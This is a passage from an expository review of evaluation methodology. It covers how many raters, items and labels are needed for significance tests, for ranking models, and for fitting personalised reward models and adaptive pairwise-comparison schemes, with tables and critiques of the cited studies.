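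A pool this small can make a test look more powerful than it is. In a bootstrap from five raters with one label per item, the gold label and model A's answer come from the same person one time in five, and then they always match. If two different people agree on 60% of yes-or-no questions, A would agree with the gold labels on 68%. Random answers agree 50% of the time, so A's lead over chance grows from 10 points to 18, and its lead over model B grows in proportion. The number of items needed to detect A's lead over B falls by about two-thirds.

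This may partly explain why accuracy seemed to require 5,000 labels on DICES but only 500 on the toxicity data when raters were drawn separately for each item. It also means the five-rater experiment doesn't show how well five people represent the other 118. To measure that, an analyst would have to compare many groups of five with raters outside each group.

### Items or raters per item

Researchers with a fixed budget can collect labels for more items or from more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used a simulator to study this choice. They fitted one distribution to the items' average ratings and another to the spread of ratings within items, then generated as many new labels as they wanted. With 1,000 items, a significant difference in mean absolute error still required at least 25 raters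 per item, or 25,000 labels.

That number depends on how different the two simulated models are, so it is not a general minimum. The simulation also treats labels as independent across items, as if each person rated only one. If the same 25 people rated every item, the DICES results suggest the requirement would be higher. Some of the source datasets have only five ratings per item, so the simulator's predictions for larger panels depend on the assumed distributions.

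Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested fixed budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with K between 1 and 500. They also used a simulator with independent labels, this time for categorical answers. The table shows the best split at the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with ε = 0.3. Total variation sums the differences between the model's and the raters' shares of each answer. The two Jobs datasets contain answers to different questions about job-related tweets.

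| Dataset | Best split for accuracy | Best split for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 items × 1 rater | 8 items × 120 raters |
| DICES | 1,000 items × 1 rater | 6 items × 80 raters |
| D3code | 1,250 items × 2 raters | 7 items × 140 raters |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 items × 1 rater | 6 items × 40 raters |
| Jobs, question 3 | 5 items × 100 raters | 1 item × 240 raters |

An example shows why the two measures lead to such different designs. Suppose 72% of people would call each conversation safe. Model A's answers follow the same distribution, while model B replaces 30% of its answers with coin tosses and so answers "safe" 65.4% of the time. With one label per item, A matches the gold label 59.7% of the time and B matches it 56.8% of the time, a three-point gap that can be detected with a large number of items. With 100 labels per item, the most common answer is almost always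 "safe" for the raters and for both models, so both models' accuracy is close to 100% and the gap disappears.

Total variation shows the opposite pattern. With one label, each distribution is either all "safe" or all "unsafe", so total variation gives no more information than accuracy. With 100 labels, the shares are close to 72% for the raters and A, and to 65.4% for B, which makes B's error visible. Question 3 in the Jobs data is an exception for accuracy, perhaps because a single label rarely identifies the most common of its 12 possible answers, which accounts for only about 27% of responses.

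Homan and colleagues give a similar explanation for a measure that counts the items on which A has the smaller error. If A's error is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins the item, and it would still win if a new sample changed its error to 0.11. Extra raters make the errors more precise but often leave the winner unchanged, so extra items help more. MAE uses the size of the errors, so it benefits more from extra raters. In the fixed-budget simulations, however, the best K for counting wins ranged from 1 to 80, so the choice of measure alone does not determine the best K.

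Even eight items are too few for testing a real model. Tests with one or eight items work in the simulator because B has the same error rate on every item, so a few items are enough to reveal its errors. A real model may fail only on certain topics, which an eight-item test could easily miss.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, provided each label is more likely right than wrong. Taking a majority vote of three labels increases the average difference in measured accuracy by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items helps more, because it reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if majority voting improves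 labels mainly where this helps the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive. It also assumes that each item has a correct answer, so it does not apply when the aim is to measure the spread of opinion.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for measuring the range of opinion. They say about 1,000 labels can be enough if the split between items and raters suits the measure. The DICES bootstrap supports this for MAE when ε is 0.3, but not when ε is 0.2 and raters are tracked. It doesn't support it for accuracy in either case.

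### From two models to a ranking

These experiments test whether ratings can put two models in the right order. They do not fit a Bradley-Terry model to choices between items, so they apply to preference rankings only by analogy. The problem of repeated raters should carry over, because it follows from the variance formula, but the required budgets should not. In a ranking of chatbots, a prompt on which people compare two answers corresponds to an item in these experiments.

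*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) ranks many translation systems at once. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three raters for each of 181 documents. Riley and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and measured stability as the chance that a second study would preserve the direction of every significant difference found in the first.

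At an equal budget, collecting one rating per document produced consistently more stable rankings than collecting two ratings on half as many documents. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with unrestricted assignment. Pairwise comparison has this advantage by design, since the same rater sees both items.

Dividing the work equally among raters improved stability for English–German but reduced it for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters agreed closely on the overall order of the systems (average tau 0.85) but much less on single documents (0.29). Any one of them who rated many documents therefore produced much the same final ranking as the others, while dividing the documents among several raters added noise. With only seven raters for one language pair and six for the other, these data cannot show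 how stability changes in a large panel.

Anand and colleagues collected over 120,000 preference comparisons of seven speech systems from 1,915 listeners, about 63 per listener, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to rank the systems. They then compared rankings from fewer listeners with the ranking from all of them. The Spearman correlation reached 0.95 with about 100 listeners for seven systems and about 200 for five.

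The threshold probably explains why the larger set of systems needed fewer listeners. Swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.96 among seven systems and to 0.90 among five, so a ranking with one such swap meets the threshold only in the larger set. Such a swap is likely because the second and third systems were statistically tied even in the full data.

One hundred listeners would supply about 6,300 comparisons, whereas Kinnear and colleagues' guideline of ten comparisons per item gives only 70 for seven systems. The speech study had to average over ten languages and thousands of sentences, and several of its systems were close in quality. With 200 listeners, Anand and colleagues needed about 1,000 different sentences to reach the same threshold for five or seven systems, and about 500 for three.

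The order of the systems needed less data to stabilize than their scores did. With 100 listeners and seven systems, the 95% intervals were 21 points wide on average, about four times the gap between the second and third systems. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing whether language models could replace human annotators. Models that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100, although the test statistic was still changing.

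## Experiments with reward models that learn an embedding for each rater

The resampling experiments measure how well a sample of raters represents a population, not how well a model can predict one person's choices. Much of the evidence on predicting an individual's choices comes from reward models.

A chatbot can produce an unlimited number of answers, so no study can collect enough comparisons to give each answer its own Bradley-Terry score. A reward model instead computes the score from the text of the prompt and the answer. It is a neural network, usually a language model with a new final layer. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly, or generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

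### Three designs

In the simplest design, a developer trains one network on all raters' labels. At the other extreme, the developer trains a separate network for each rater, using only that rater's labels. A latent-embedding reward model lies between the two. All raters share a network that turns a prompt x and an answer y into d features, φ(x, y). Each rater h has a vector w_h of d weights, and the rater's score for the answer is the inner product w_h · φ(x, y), as in the five-essay example.

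Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. Two other groups published essentially the same architecture in 2025. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call theirs PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*), and Bose, Xiong and colleagues call theirs *LoRe*, short for low-rank reward modelling.

The designs differ greatly in how many parameters must be learned from a new rater's labels. Barreto and colleagues used Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, but in most of their tests they learned only 32 weights for each rater. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all three designs and found that a separate model needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to reach its full accuracy, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for the same result. This was despite their attempt to help the separate models by freezing most of the network when a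 rater gave 40 answers or fewer. Few people will make 500 comparisons, so the practical choice is between a shared model and an embedding.

### Training the features and fitting a new rater

Each training label for an embedding model must identify the rater who gave it, though a number can be used instead of a name. The training algorithm adjusts the features and the rater vectors together to make the observed choices more probable. This is harder than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, partly because many solutions make identical predictions. For example, doubling every feature and halving every rater vector leaves the predictions unchanged.

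Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from random starting vectors gave uneven results, especially for new raters. They instead start from a singular value decomposition of the table of labels, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the labels. They also penalise large weights. Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

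A held-out rater then labels a few pairs. The features stay frozen, so only that rater's d weights have to be learned. Logistic regression on the differences between the paired feature vectors finds the weights that best explain the rater's choices. Suppose the frozen features are the vectors of the five essays from the first example. If a new rater prefers D to B, the difference is (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2), which raises the rater's second weight relative to the first. Unlike the joint training, this step can't get stuck in a local optimum.

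### How many labels a new rater needs

Barreto and colleagues simulated the raters so that they could measure accuracy against known preferences. They took prompts and pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. They computed 13 features of each answer, such as its length, the share of its words that are adverbs and the share that also appear in the prompt. A simulated rater likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters, and always chooses the answer with the higher total. The reward model had no access to these features and had to learn its own from the labels.

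The standard set-up had 60 training raters and 500 held-out raters, each with a 70% chance of liking any given feature. The table shows how often a model with d = 32 predicted the held-out raters' choices.

| Labels from each held-out rater | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The shared model, which ignores who the rater is and needs no labels from new raters, was correct 62.6% of the time. The embedding model was less accurate than the shared model with one to five labels, but eight points more accurate with ten. Thirty labels brought most of the remaining gain, although the 99% interval for that result is wide (±7.9 points).

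These raters never contradict themselves, so a perfect model would reach 100%. The errors that remain at 90 labels must therefore come from the learned features, the fitting procedure or a lack of labels.

Personal weights helped only when the features had been learned from labels that identified the rater. Barreto and colleagues also fitted a new final layer on the trained shared model's 1,024 features, using ten labels from each held-out rater. This model was correct 62.9% of the time, hardly better than with no adjustment. A likely reason is that a feature that half of the raters like and half dislike does not improve a shared model's predictions, so training may not preserve it. Two larger personalised networks did worse than the shared model even with 100 labels per rater, with accuracies of about 57% and 56%.

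Five labels from a new rater were enough for PReF to predict that rater's choices more accurately than a shared model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Attributes, a dataset they built in which the language model GPT-4o simulates 84 raters. Each rater has two traits, such as a preference for concise answers and for formal ones. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, a measure of how well a model separates pairs in which the rater chose the first answer from pairs in which the rater chose the second. With fewer than ten labels from a new rater, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than the shared model's.

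This is probably partly because the raters vary in fewer ways than those in Barreto and colleagues' experiment, and partly because PReF, unlike that experiment, uses adaptive selection, which makes its five answers more informative than five answers about random pairs. On the same dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF's score rose from 77% after five answers to 83% after ten and 85% after 20, although they call this measure AUC in the text and a win rate in the table's caption.

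In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) represent each person with a written profile instead of a vector. A language model reads the person's earlier choices, describes what they seem to want in the current situation, writes weighted criteria and scores the answers against them. They tested it on a benchmark of choices by 131 real visitors to Chatbot Arena, whom an earlier group had selected for their strongly personal preferences.

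| Earlier choices per user | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

A shared Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size scored 67.2%. The written profile therefore needed three choices to beat it, and a fourth made no measurable difference. A written profile may need fewer labels than an embedding because the language model has already learned which tastes tend to go together. Someone who twice picks the shorter answer, for example, probably dislikes padding in general. But the result doesn't show that three labels are enough to fit a vector of weights. Zhang and colleagues also used this test to decide on three choices, so the 72.7% may be slightly too high.

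### Raters and labels for learning the features

The labels needed from a new rater are only part of the total, because other people must first supply the labels that train the features. The experiments divided the labeling among people in very different ways.

| Experiment | Training raters | Labels per training rater | Labels per new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, standard set-up | 60 simulated | About 3,200 | 30 |
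| PReF, Attributes | About 67 simulated | 80 | 5–40 |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 9 |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 real | About 3.8 | About 3.9 |

Barreto and colleagues tested the effect of the number of raters by training on 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of them. Accuracy for held-out raters rose with the number of training raters, as their theory predicts. But the total number of labels rose too. The appendix shows that they lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters so that each would supply roughly the same number of labels. The run with 100 raters therefore used five times as many labels and training steps as the run with 20.

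The gain could come from the greater variety of raters, the additional labels or the longer training. The experiment supports the advice to recruit more people when each gives as many labels as before. It does not test the suggestion from their bounds that a fixed budget should go to many raters with one label each. A fairer test would compare 20 raters giving 5,000 labels each with 100 raters giving 1,000 each. None of the experiments in the table makes this kind of comparison.

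Bose and colleagues varied the number of labels per rater while keeping the raters fixed. In their dataset, paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Of the 40 workers with at least 50 labels, 20 were used for training and 20 were held out. Increasing the labels per training worker from 100 to 150 raised accuracy for held-out workers from 60.0% to 64.3% with the shared model and from 66.2% to 66.7% with LoRe, so LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4. A shared model that looks weak may therefore only need more labels. However, with 20 workers in each group, a different choice of workers could change these figures.

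Shenfeld and colleagues also found that PReF's features improved with more training data, and that the gap in accuracy between small and large networks shrank as the data grew. They increased the size of the whole dataset, so this result does not separate the effect of more raters from that of more labels per rater either.

### Disagreement between raters

Barreto and colleagues controlled disagreement through the probability p that a rater likes each feature. At p = 0.5, two random raters choose differently on half of all pairs on average, so no shared model can exceed 50% accuracy for new raters. As p approaches 1, the raters become alike and a shared model can predict them well. In their experiments, the shared model's accuracy fell sharply as disagreement grew, but the embedding model's accuracy hardly changed when it had 32 or more learned features.

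The embedding model was also more robust to unrepresentative training raters. In another experiment, the held-out raters liked each feature with a probability of 65%, while this probability varied for the training raters. A mismatch reduced the accuracy of both models, but the shared model's accuracy fell much more. This makes sense because a shared model learns the average preference of its training raters, whereas an embedding model uses them mainly to learn which features matter.

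PersonalLLM, a dataset with more than 10,000 prompts, allows a similar test with different simulated raters. Ten existing reward models score eight answers to each prompt, and each simulated rater is a weighted mixture of those models. A parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. At α = 0.001, nearly every rater has almost all its weight on one model. At α = 0.1, one or two models still usually dominate a rater's mixture, although Bose and colleagues call this setting "near uniform".

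Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 training raters with 45 labels each and 1,000 held-out raters with nine each. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to compare LoRe with their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the accuracy for held-out raters in both papers.

| α | Shared, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Shared, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues | VRF, Lee and colleagues |
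|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |

In both papers, the best personalised model's advantage over the shared model grows as raters disagree more. But Bose and colleagues find that LoRe beats the shared model by 3 to 7 points, while Lee and colleagues find that it does about 2 points worse.

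The difference may be due to how much of the network was trained. Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained only a linear layer on top of it, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a small language model. Full retraining may have helped the shared model more than it helped LoRe. PReF did even worse in Lee and colleagues' tests. At α = 0.001, it predicted 94.4% of choices by its training raters but only 81.1% by held-out raters, so high accuracy for existing users is weak evidence of accuracy for new ones.

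In each of these papers, the proposed method also ranks first. The shared model is a more useful reference point because it is a standard method that appears in all the papers.

### The number of features

The best number of features depends on how many ways raters differ and how many labels each new rater will give. A model with too few features cannot represent some differences in taste, but each added feature is another weight to estimate from a new rater's labels. Barreto and colleagues add that a model with too much freedom may in effect learn a separate reward model for each training rater, and its features would then not transfer to anyone else.

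In their experiment, models with 32 and 128 features, more than the 13 that generated the choices, kept improving slightly beyond 30 labels per new rater. A network that learns its features from text may spread one true feature over several learned ones, so the number of learned features is not a reliable guide to how many tastes people have.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that far fewer features were useful. With 40 labels from each new rater, adding features beyond six brought little improvement. A singular value decomposition of the training labels gave roughly the same number, because the patterns after the first few explained little more of the variation. A developer could therefore choose the number of features from the training data, before collecting any labels from new raters. However, GPT-4o again simulated the raters, and real people may differ in more ways.

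The theoretical requirement of about d + d²/m labels per rater explains why the number of features matters, but it does not predict these results closely. Only the first term applies once the features are frozen, and a model can beat chance with fewer than d labels. For example, Barreto and colleagues' model reached 70.5% accuracy with ten labels and 32 weights.

### Real raters in PRISM

PRISM is the main dataset for testing these methods on a large and varied group of real people. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants rated alternative answers from 1 to 100, and researchers convert these ratings into pairwise choices. Even after Bose and colleagues removed participants with fewer than six conversations, the remaining 643 training raters and 643 held-out raters had fewer than four labels each for training or fitting.

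The table compares accuracy on PRISM across three papers. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to turn a rater's labelled examples directly into a vector. PAL is based on the ideal-point model.

| Paper | Shared model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 59.7% | VRF, 61.6% |
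| Zhang and colleagues | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% | – | P-GenRM, 65.3% |

The first two rows show results for held-out raters. The third row is for 720 PRISM participants in the filtered benchmark that Zhang and colleagues also used for Chatbot Arena, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

LoRe's ten-point lead in the first row is the only large gain for an embedding method, and Lee and colleagues did not reproduce it. In their experiments, LoRe and the shared model differ by half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. A ten-point gain from fewer than four labels would also be surprising, because Barreto and colleagues' consistent raters had to give more than five labels before an embedding helped at all. Giving every held-out rater the average weights of the training raters would test how much of LoRe's gain comes from personalisation. If accuracy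 stayed close to 71%, most of the gain would come from a better shared prediction.

Without that result, the personalised models in the table appear to gain only about one or two points over a shared model on PRISM, and several appear to do worse. VPL scores below the shared model in all three papers. The two newest methods, VRF and P-GenRM, score 1.4 and 2.0 points above it.

Shenfeld and colleagues also report results under the name PRISM, but with labels from GPT-4o, which was given the participants' profiles and asked to choose as they might. They simulated the labels because PReF needs overlapping judgements, and PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so different people almost never judged the same pair (K = 1). The simulated data has 50 raters for each pair and about 110,000 labels in total. Shenfeld and colleagues also selected controversial prompts and rewrote one answer in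 each pair to suit a particular participant, which makes the raters disagree more.

On these labels, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Answers written with each participant's own instructions to the chatbot won only 61.9% of the time. The judge was again a language model playing the participant, so the experiment shows that PReF can learn how GPT-4o interprets a profile, but not whether the participants themselves would have made the same choices.

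Shenfeld and colleagues ran one small test with real people, 28 volunteers who were mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in scientific fields at Harvard and MIT. The researchers fitted each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteer then chose 15 times between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's standard answer. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. Some volunteers nearly always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

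This test shows that features learned from simulated raters can be useful to real ones. But it compares PReF with GPT-4o's default style, not with a shared model fitted to the volunteers' choices. If most of these scientists liked concise answers, a single adjustment for the whole group might have beaten the default style almost as often as PReF did.

Barreto and colleagues ran an intermediate test that used existing reward models in place of human raters. These models had learned from real human choices, so their preferences did not follow from 13 known features. The researchers used eight such models on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. In each case they trained on all but one, then used 50 labels to fit the one left out. The embedding model equalled or beat the shared model in most cases. However, the researchers had first removed every pair on which two or fewer of these substitute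 raters disagreed with the majority, and a shared model would have done well on those pairs.

### When a shared model predicts better

A shared model gives every new rater the same prediction, which is wrong to the extent that the rater is unusual. A personal fit can correct this, but it adds random error because it rests on few labels. The simplest case has a single weight that varies between raters with variance τ², and labels that each measure it with error variance σ². If the average weight is known, the expected squared errors after n labels are:

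- τ² for the average rater's weight
- σ²/n for a weight fitted only to the rater's own labels
- τ²σ²/(nτ² + σ²) for the best compromise between the two

The personal fit is better than the average only when n is greater than σ²/τ². This threshold is high when raters have similar tastes (small τ²) or are inconsistent (large σ²). Shrinking the personal fit towards the average always gives a lower error than using either alone. With σ²/τ² = 8, the errors in units of τ² are as follows.

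| Labels from the rater | Average weight | Own labels only | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Real comparisons give less direct evidence of a rater's weights, but Barreto and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Their method fits a new rater's weights only to that rater's labels. It does worse than the shared model with five labels but better by ten. Shrinking the weights towards those of the average training rater would probably have removed most of the early disadvantage. PReF penalises large weights, but this pulls them towards zero, which represents a rater with no preferences, rather than towards the average rater.

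VRF comes closer to the ideal compromise. It represents each rater as a probability distribution instead of a single point. A network maps each of the rater's labelled pairs to a distribution. The product of these is the rater's overall distribution, which narrows as labels accumulate. VRF then weights each shared feature by how closely the rater's distribution matches the distribution learned for that feature. During training, a penalty keeps raters' distributions close to the patterns found across the population.

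Lee and colleagues tested VRF on held-out PRISM participants with one, three, five, seven and nine labelled pairs. VRF was the most accurate method at every number of pairs. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest (1.9 points) with a single pair, where shrinkage should help most. VRF's probabilities were also better calibrated than the shared model's. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 2.7 points for VRF and 8.4 for the shared model.

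Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining a person's own choices with those of similar people. On Chatbot Arena, averaging 16 profiles written from a person's own choices gave 73.9% accuracy. Adding scores based on eight similar users raised this to 75.9%, but adding scores based on 16 similar users lowered it to 72.6%. Using only the scores based on eight similar users gave 66.9%, about the same as the shared model. Other people's labels can supplement a rater's own, but giving them too much weight removes the advantage of personalisation.

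### Why simulated raters are easier to predict

Lee and colleagues tested the same methods, with the same kind of network, on simulated and real raters. For held-out raters, VRF beat the shared model by 4.6 points on the simulated choices in PersonalLLM at α = 0.001. On real choices, the margin was 2.0 points for Reddit summaries (with 150 labels per training worker) and 1.4 points for PRISM. The datasets differ in other ways, but the simulations have several properties that favour embeddings.

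The simulated populations contain few kinds of rater. An error-free label can at best halve the number of kinds a new rater could still be, just as it can at best halve the number of possible rankings, so identifying the rater's kind exactly requires a minimum number of labels.

| Simulated population | Kinds of rater | Minimum number of error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM at α = 0.001 | About 10 | 4 |
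| Attributes | 84 | 7 |
| Barreto and colleagues | 8,192 | 13 |

These minimums are close to the numbers of labels that worked in the experiments. Nine labels are plenty for LoRe if it mainly has to identify which of ten reward models a rater copies. Real people's preferences do not fall into ten types, so a model may learn much less about a real person from nine labels.

The simulated raters are also unusually consistent. Barreto and colleagues' raters and those in PersonalLLM always choose the higher-scoring answer. Bose and colleagues made the choices even clearer by pairing each rater's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring of the eight. If real raters chose against their own usual preference 25% of the time, a label would carry at most 0.19 bits of information instead of one, so the minimum number of labels would rise more than fivefold. Even a perfect model would predict only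 75% of choices correctly.

A third advantage is that the simulated preferences have the form an embedding model assumes, a weighted sum with fixed weights. Barreto and colleagues' raters weight fixed features, and the PersonalLLM raters weight the scores of ten reward models. Real preferences can change with the situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving but long ones in casual conversation. A single vector can represent this person only if the learned features also capture the situation.

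Finally, a simulated rater can label as many pairs as the researchers want, including pairs that other raters have judged. The simulated raters in the standard Barreto set-up gave about 3,200 training labels each, more than 800 times as many as the PRISM participants in Bose and colleagues' experiment. Two people in PRISM who prefer different styles of answer are usually reacting to different prompts, so a model cannot easily separate differences in taste from differences in subject. Shenfeld and colleagues say that an important goal for future work is to build a large dataset in which many real people judge the same pairs.

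## Experiments that choose which pairs to compare

PReF could learn about a new rater from a few answers partly because it chose which pairs the rater saw. Adaptive selection can also reduce the number of labels needed for a shared ranking, because raters who are shown random pairs spend much of their time on comparisons with a predictable winner.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the difference between two scores is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. Evenly matched items give the maximum, 0.25, and items three points apart give 18% of that. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs give about half of the maximum on average. Even ideal pairing would therefore save only a little over half of the comparisons needed to estimate the scores. The saving can be larger if raters rarely make mistakes, or if the goal is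 only to find the best few items.

Sorting methods try to pair closely matched items without estimating scores. A Swiss tournament, borrowed from chess, pairs items at random in the first round and then pairs items with the same number of wins. Ordinary sorting algorithms, such as the binary insertion described earlier, treat every answer as final and never repeat a pair. A third group of methods estimates each item's score and its uncertainty during the experiment, and selects the pairs with the highest expected information gain.

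### One round of selection by information gain

Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing and Information Gain*, developed a method of this kind called ASAP. Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate every item's score from all the labels so far, as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation.
2. For each candidate pair, calculate the chance of each result and the new distributions that each result would produce.
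3. Measure how far each result would move the distributions from their current position, and average the two distances, weighted by the chance of each result. This average is the expected information gain.
4. Select a batch of pairs with high expected gains that together link all the items.
5. Collect labels for those pairs and return to the first step.

The table works through steps 2 and 3 for three pairs, assuming that each comparison adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

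| Estimated lead | Standard deviation of each score | Chance that the leader wins | Change in each score if it wins | Change in each score if it loses | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 96% | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.11 |

The first pair is the best choice. The second is just as close, but earlier labels have shown that the items are nearly equal, so another label would add little information. In the third pair, an upset would change the scores a lot but has only a 4% chance of happening. A rule based only on the lead would rate the first two pairs equally.

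ASAP selects N − 1 pairs per batch, or 19 for 20 items, and every item appears in at least one of them. Without this requirement, ASAP compared some items much more often than others and was less accurate. Batches also let several raters work at once. ASAP re-estimates all the scores from all the labels, whereas most earlier methods saved computing time by updating only the scores of the two items compared. ASAP saves time by skipping most pairs with a predictable winner.

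### Measured savings

Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated 200 items with scores spread over five points and aimed for a root-mean-square error of 0.15. ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons, while Hybrid-MST, an earlier information-gain method, needed 10,550. For 20 items and the same target, they estimated that judging would take 40 minutes with ASAP and 120 with Hybrid-MST, or 480 and 1,440 comparisons at their assumed five seconds each. Both methods are adaptive, so these figures don't show how much ASAP saves over random pairing.

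In simulations with 20 items, the information-gain methods estimated scores more accurately than Quicksort or a Swiss tournament, but had no clear advantage in Spearman correlation. Their advantage also depended on how spread out the scores were. When all 20 scores lay within one point of each other, ASAP compared every pair about equally often, because almost every pair was closely matched.

Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, later tested methods from all three groups on one synthetic dataset and two real datasets of votes on the quality of compressed or otherwise degraded images and videos. They let each algorithm choose pairs, answered each choice with a randomly drawn vote on that pair, and compared the resulting scores with those from the complete data. With 10% of the complete data, correlations for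 the adaptive information-gain methods ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 and were mostly above 0.9. With 35%, most methods came close to 1.

In the complete data, 15 people judged every pair. For 16 versions of an image, that is 120 pairs and 1,800 votes, so 10% is 180 votes, an average of 1.5 per pair. Mohammadi and Ascenso's conclusion that "just 10% of all possible pairs" is enough therefore overstates the saving. With 180 votes, each version appears in about 22 comparisons, close to Kinnear and colleagues' guideline of 20 for ordinary comparative judgement.

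Sorting saved more in a study where each person ranked a set of medical images alone. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, asked two technicians to rank 50 brain scans by how badly movement had blurred them. The standard sorting algorithm TimSort chose each pair after the previous answer. The technicians needed 206 and 211 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 1,225. One technician also ranked 30 scans in 105 comparisons instead of 435, and 70 scans in 310 instead of 2,415.

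These counts are slightly below 215, the theoretical minimum for guaranteeing a full order of 50 items. One likely reason is that the technicians could answer "no difference", so they did not have to separate every pair of scans. Sorting reduced the time less than it reduced the number of comparisons. The more experienced technician spent 3.2 seconds on each comparison when sorting and 1.2 when judging all pairs, so the total time fell only from 25 minutes to 11.

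The two technicians' rankings agreed slightly better after sorting than after judging all pairs, with intraclass correlations of 0.77 versus 0.71. With only two raters, this is weak evidence that sorting improves agreement, but it suggests that judging fewer pairs did little to reduce it. Nobody knew the true order, so the study could not measure accuracy.

Sorting is likely to do worse when answers are less consistent, because one early mistake can misplace an item permanently. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that Quicksort performed poorly in simulations of collecting labels for reward models. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, runs a Swiss tournament but can also pair items with different numbers of wins, and it chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p). With 100 simulated items, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons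 on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to reach a higher correlation with the true values.

Better pairing alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold saving. The simulated values had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, at most a little over one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. With a spread this narrow, random pairs provide at least two-thirds of the maximum information, so ideal pairing should save well under half of the comparisons. Much of the saving probably came from differences in how the methods turned labels into scores. The experiment ranked a fixed list of items and did not train a reward model.

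Apart from the brain scans, these experiments drew each answer from a formula or from pooled votes, as if a different person gave each label. The reduction in labels needed therefore applies to random error within raters, not to differences between them. In the earlier example of ten raters with 100 labels each, choosing pairs so that each label gave as much information as two would lower the standard error only from 0.072 to 0.071.

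### How little a parametric model helps

Adaptive selection can save many more comparisons when a study needs only part of the ranking. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses an algorithm that compares each item with random opponents and keeps a confidence interval around its win rate. Once the interval shows which group an item belongs to, such as the top ten or the rest, the algorithm stops testing it. The remaining comparisons go to items near the boundary between groups.

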